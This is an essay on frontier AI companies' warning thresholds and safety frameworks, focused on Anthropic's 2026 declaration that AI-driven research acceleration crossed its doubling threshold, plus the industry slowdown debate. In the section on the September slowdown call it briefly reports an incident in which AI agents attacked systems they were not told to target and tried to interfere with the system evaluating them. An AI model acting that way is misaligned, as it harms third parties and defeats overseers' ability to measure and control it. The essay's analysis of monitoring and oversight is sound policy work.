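The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic defined ASL-2, for its models at the time, and ASL-3, for the next level of risk, and promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that this meant that, before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to publish the ability thresholds and the "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was nearing those thresholds.

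Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024 and dropped its promise to define each level's tests one level ahead. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections after finding that the model might help novices make biological weapons. By then its policy had high-level thresholds for ASL-4 but no detailed warning sign evaluations. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that the board must approve any change in consultation with a trust meant to hold the company accountable.

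The same release also shows the method working as a safety margin should. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but applied them because it could no longer rule out the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let it deploy a model under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. This wording keeps a margin but leaves its size to the company's judgement, whereas the 2023 policy gave a number.

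*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends commitments that companies expect to rewrite. Karnofsky argues that research thorough enough to justify a detailed rule could take decades, so companies can instead publish rough "if-then" commitments, try them, and correct them. He suggests that critics look less at rigour than at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open. By that standard, revising the 2023 policy was not a failure in itself. But a company has most reason to loosen an alert level just as its models approach it, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether a revision fixes a mistake or weakens the commitment.

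By August 2026 Anthropic was working under version 3 of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company wrote the original when language models were essentially chat interfaces. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't provide them. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead separates the safeguards Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what the company plans to do itself. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

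In his newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads this as a plan of action with no binding commitments. He picks out three parts that might still matter: a risk report every three to six months, a public roadmap of safety work, and points at which senior figures can veto a large advance. Three to six months is a long gap between reports at the current pace, since models' time horizons can more than triple in six months.

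### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses "early warning evaluations". Each has an alert level meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous ability before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. To leave any time for a response, its margin would therefore have to be wider than sixfold, which was Anthropic's whole margin in 2023. A September 2025 revision added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

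The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development. OpenAI first runs automated tests, using scores set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a level. Experts then investigate more closely. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

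One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement is by enabling the company to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The same acceleration could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's, so a statement that a company is below its own threshold means little unless it specifies the threshold.

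### Two years' progress in one

Anthropic's threshold became relevant in 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. This second route also requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further.

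In its August risk report, Anthropic said progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. They could reasonably lean that way even with a factor so close to 2, because under the policy the cause of the speed-up also matters. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had begun for reasons other than AI.

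Later estimates went down as well as up:

| Source of the estimate | Size of the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's study, 5 November | 1.9 on the capability index |

METR's interval for the last figure ran from 1.5 to 2.8. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether Anthropic had crossed a line at exactly 2 was bound to be a matter of judgement. thezvi reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

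Anthropic's position changed across successive filings for its share offering. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

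The word "expect" is the policy's best feature for advance warning. Index scores lag behind the research, so a company that waited for them to show a doubling would find out too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's public report, and the filing doesn't specify the future models, the amount of acceleration they will bring, or a date.

The doubling line had no separate alert level below it. Rodriguez says Anthropic planned to have serious protections in place by the time it reached that line, including security against theft and monitoring of everything that happens in its AI development. Starting that work in time requires an earlier signal. An alert at 1.5 would have gone off no later than September, about seven weeks before the 10 November filing, and probably in August on the private figures, though even seven weeks would be a short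 time to build defences against the best-resourced hackers.

### What Anthropic has done since

The filing announced no new measures. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Zinner lists the policy's plans for this stage: ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether models behave as intended, and records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic also aims to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

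On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

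Crossing the threshold doesn't seem to have prompted the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic disclosed the delay, of more than a month, in its 26 October filing, two weeks before it declared the threshold crossed. The critic also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. But the critic accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

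A second measure addresses AI research more directly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for work meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and the company decides which work qualifies. Amodei also wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days may be enough to notice alarming behaviour in a new model, but it is much shorter than the two months that safeguards took in the example above.

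*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Comparing the delay with that gap is a fair way to judge how far it sets Anthropic back, but a poor way to judge whether six weeks is enough, which depends on how long the security and alignment work takes.

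### The smoke-filled room

Anthropic announced in a revised paragraph of a share prospectus that it had crossed a threshold it had previously written down. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. An argument Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2017 helps explain why this matters.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students answered a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the rate fell to 10 percent. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had independently had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, about 98 percent of the groups would have reported it.

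The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people looking calm. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm solves this problem without providing better evidence. Smoke under a door is a stronger sign of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

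He argued that human-level AI will have no such bell. People will be able to dispute any sign short of human-level AI itself by saying that the task turned out to be easier than it looked, as they did with chess. Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he helped achieve it two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a nuclear chain reaction was impossible, but he oversaw one in 1942.

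Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI experts, most of whom thought human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. Without a list of such predictions, nobody can notice when AI does something it wasn't expected to be able to do. Companies' alert levels are partly an attempt to write such a list.

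Wright and Fermi may not have been foolish. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If breakthroughs arrive like that, even careful forecasters would get no warning. Graded tests are useful only to the extent that AI is unlike the die, with scores that rise before it reaches human level.

The most promising reply to Yudkowsky is that people have to learn to obey fire alarms. Schools hold drills so that everyone knows what the bell means and where to go. A fairly arbitrary score could work the same way if companies and governments had agreed on it and rehearsed the response. An alert level that one company sets, interprets and can rewrite is a weak version of this. Reporting it in a prospectus makes it weaker still, since few people will know that the level has been reached.

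### The September call to slow down

Yudkowsky's prediction got a partial test on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on risk can keep up. In 2023, when models couldn't act coherently on their own, he had thought similar proposals made little sense.

Anthropic's CEO called for the AI industry to slow down because of AI's growing ability to build its successors and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, a swarm of AI agents attacked systems nobody had told it to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating its performance. Neither reason was a score crossing an alert level. The incident was easy to picture, and it seems to have been at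 least as persuasive as the trend in AI's abilities.

Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits. The last and hardest step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. David Sacks, a technology investor, questioned Amodei's motives.

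This counts against one of Yudkowsky's more specific predictions, that the heads of major AI research groups would keep dismissing such worries until the very end. Several of them said publicly, based on disputed evidence, that AI was moving too fast. Amodei spoke first, which probably made it easier for his rivals, who joined in within days. Yudkowsky's broader claim, that no sign will be beyond dispute, has held up better, since two months later METR's researchers still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed a line defined in writing.

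The supporters also agreed on less than they seemed to. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, notes that Hassabis connected the essay to his own plan for an industry body to test models before release. Altman accepted independent evaluators and did not think companies needed to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law.

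Some companies did slow down. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold in September while it built new safeguards. Anthropic's own delay followed, but the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November. Amodei had said that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, and a six-week delay is about an eighth of one year.

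Commercial risk, rather than embarrassment, probably held the companies back by then. A student who leaves a smoky room risks only looking silly, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" against less cautious competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that any slowdown has to be industry-wide and that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI. If that is right, Anthropic is trying to bring about the development that its alert level is meant to flag.

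For that reason, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should be left to regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race. A regulator could remove the penalty for slowing down by applying the same alert level to every company, but it would need access to their internal scores. ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves.

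### The case for waiting

Responding to a false alarm also does harm. Amodei mentions in his essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, an unnecessary year's delay could lead to many deaths. Karnofsky adds that people still understand the main risks of AI poorly, so premature rules, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress. After repeated false alarms, people would also learn to ignore the next one.

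The tests may also overstate what AI can do. METR's doubling in time horizon applies only to well-specified tasks, and agents' time horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks was about a twelfth of METR's headline figure. A company that responded to test scores alone could give up months of progress over an ability that barely exists outside the test.

These are good reasons to want better evidence, but they don't show that a company should do nothing until it has certainty. Suppose a response costs c if the alarm is false or true, and avoids a loss of b if the alarm is true. With a probability p that the alarm is true, responding is worthwhile when

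p × b > c

Only 40 percent of alarms were right in the earlier example of a method for detecting speed-ups. Acting on such an alarm would still be worthwhile if the loss avoided were more than two and a half times the burden of the response. Small measures, such as extra tests or tighter security, easily meet this condition, but a pause of several years may not, especially if rivals carry on.

A company can use several alert levels, with inexpensive and reversible measures at the lowest and a halt to training at the highest. This would make false alarms less harmful and give people practice in responding. It would not help with work that takes a long time, such as securing systems against government hackers, which has to start at a low alert level even though it is expensive.

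Waiting also has a downside that grows with the pace of progress. Scores from the next few models should help settle whether Anthropic's progress is 1.4 or 2 times as fast as before, but that will take four or five months. If the higher figure is right, the company will by then have made about as much progress as it used to make in eight to ten months.
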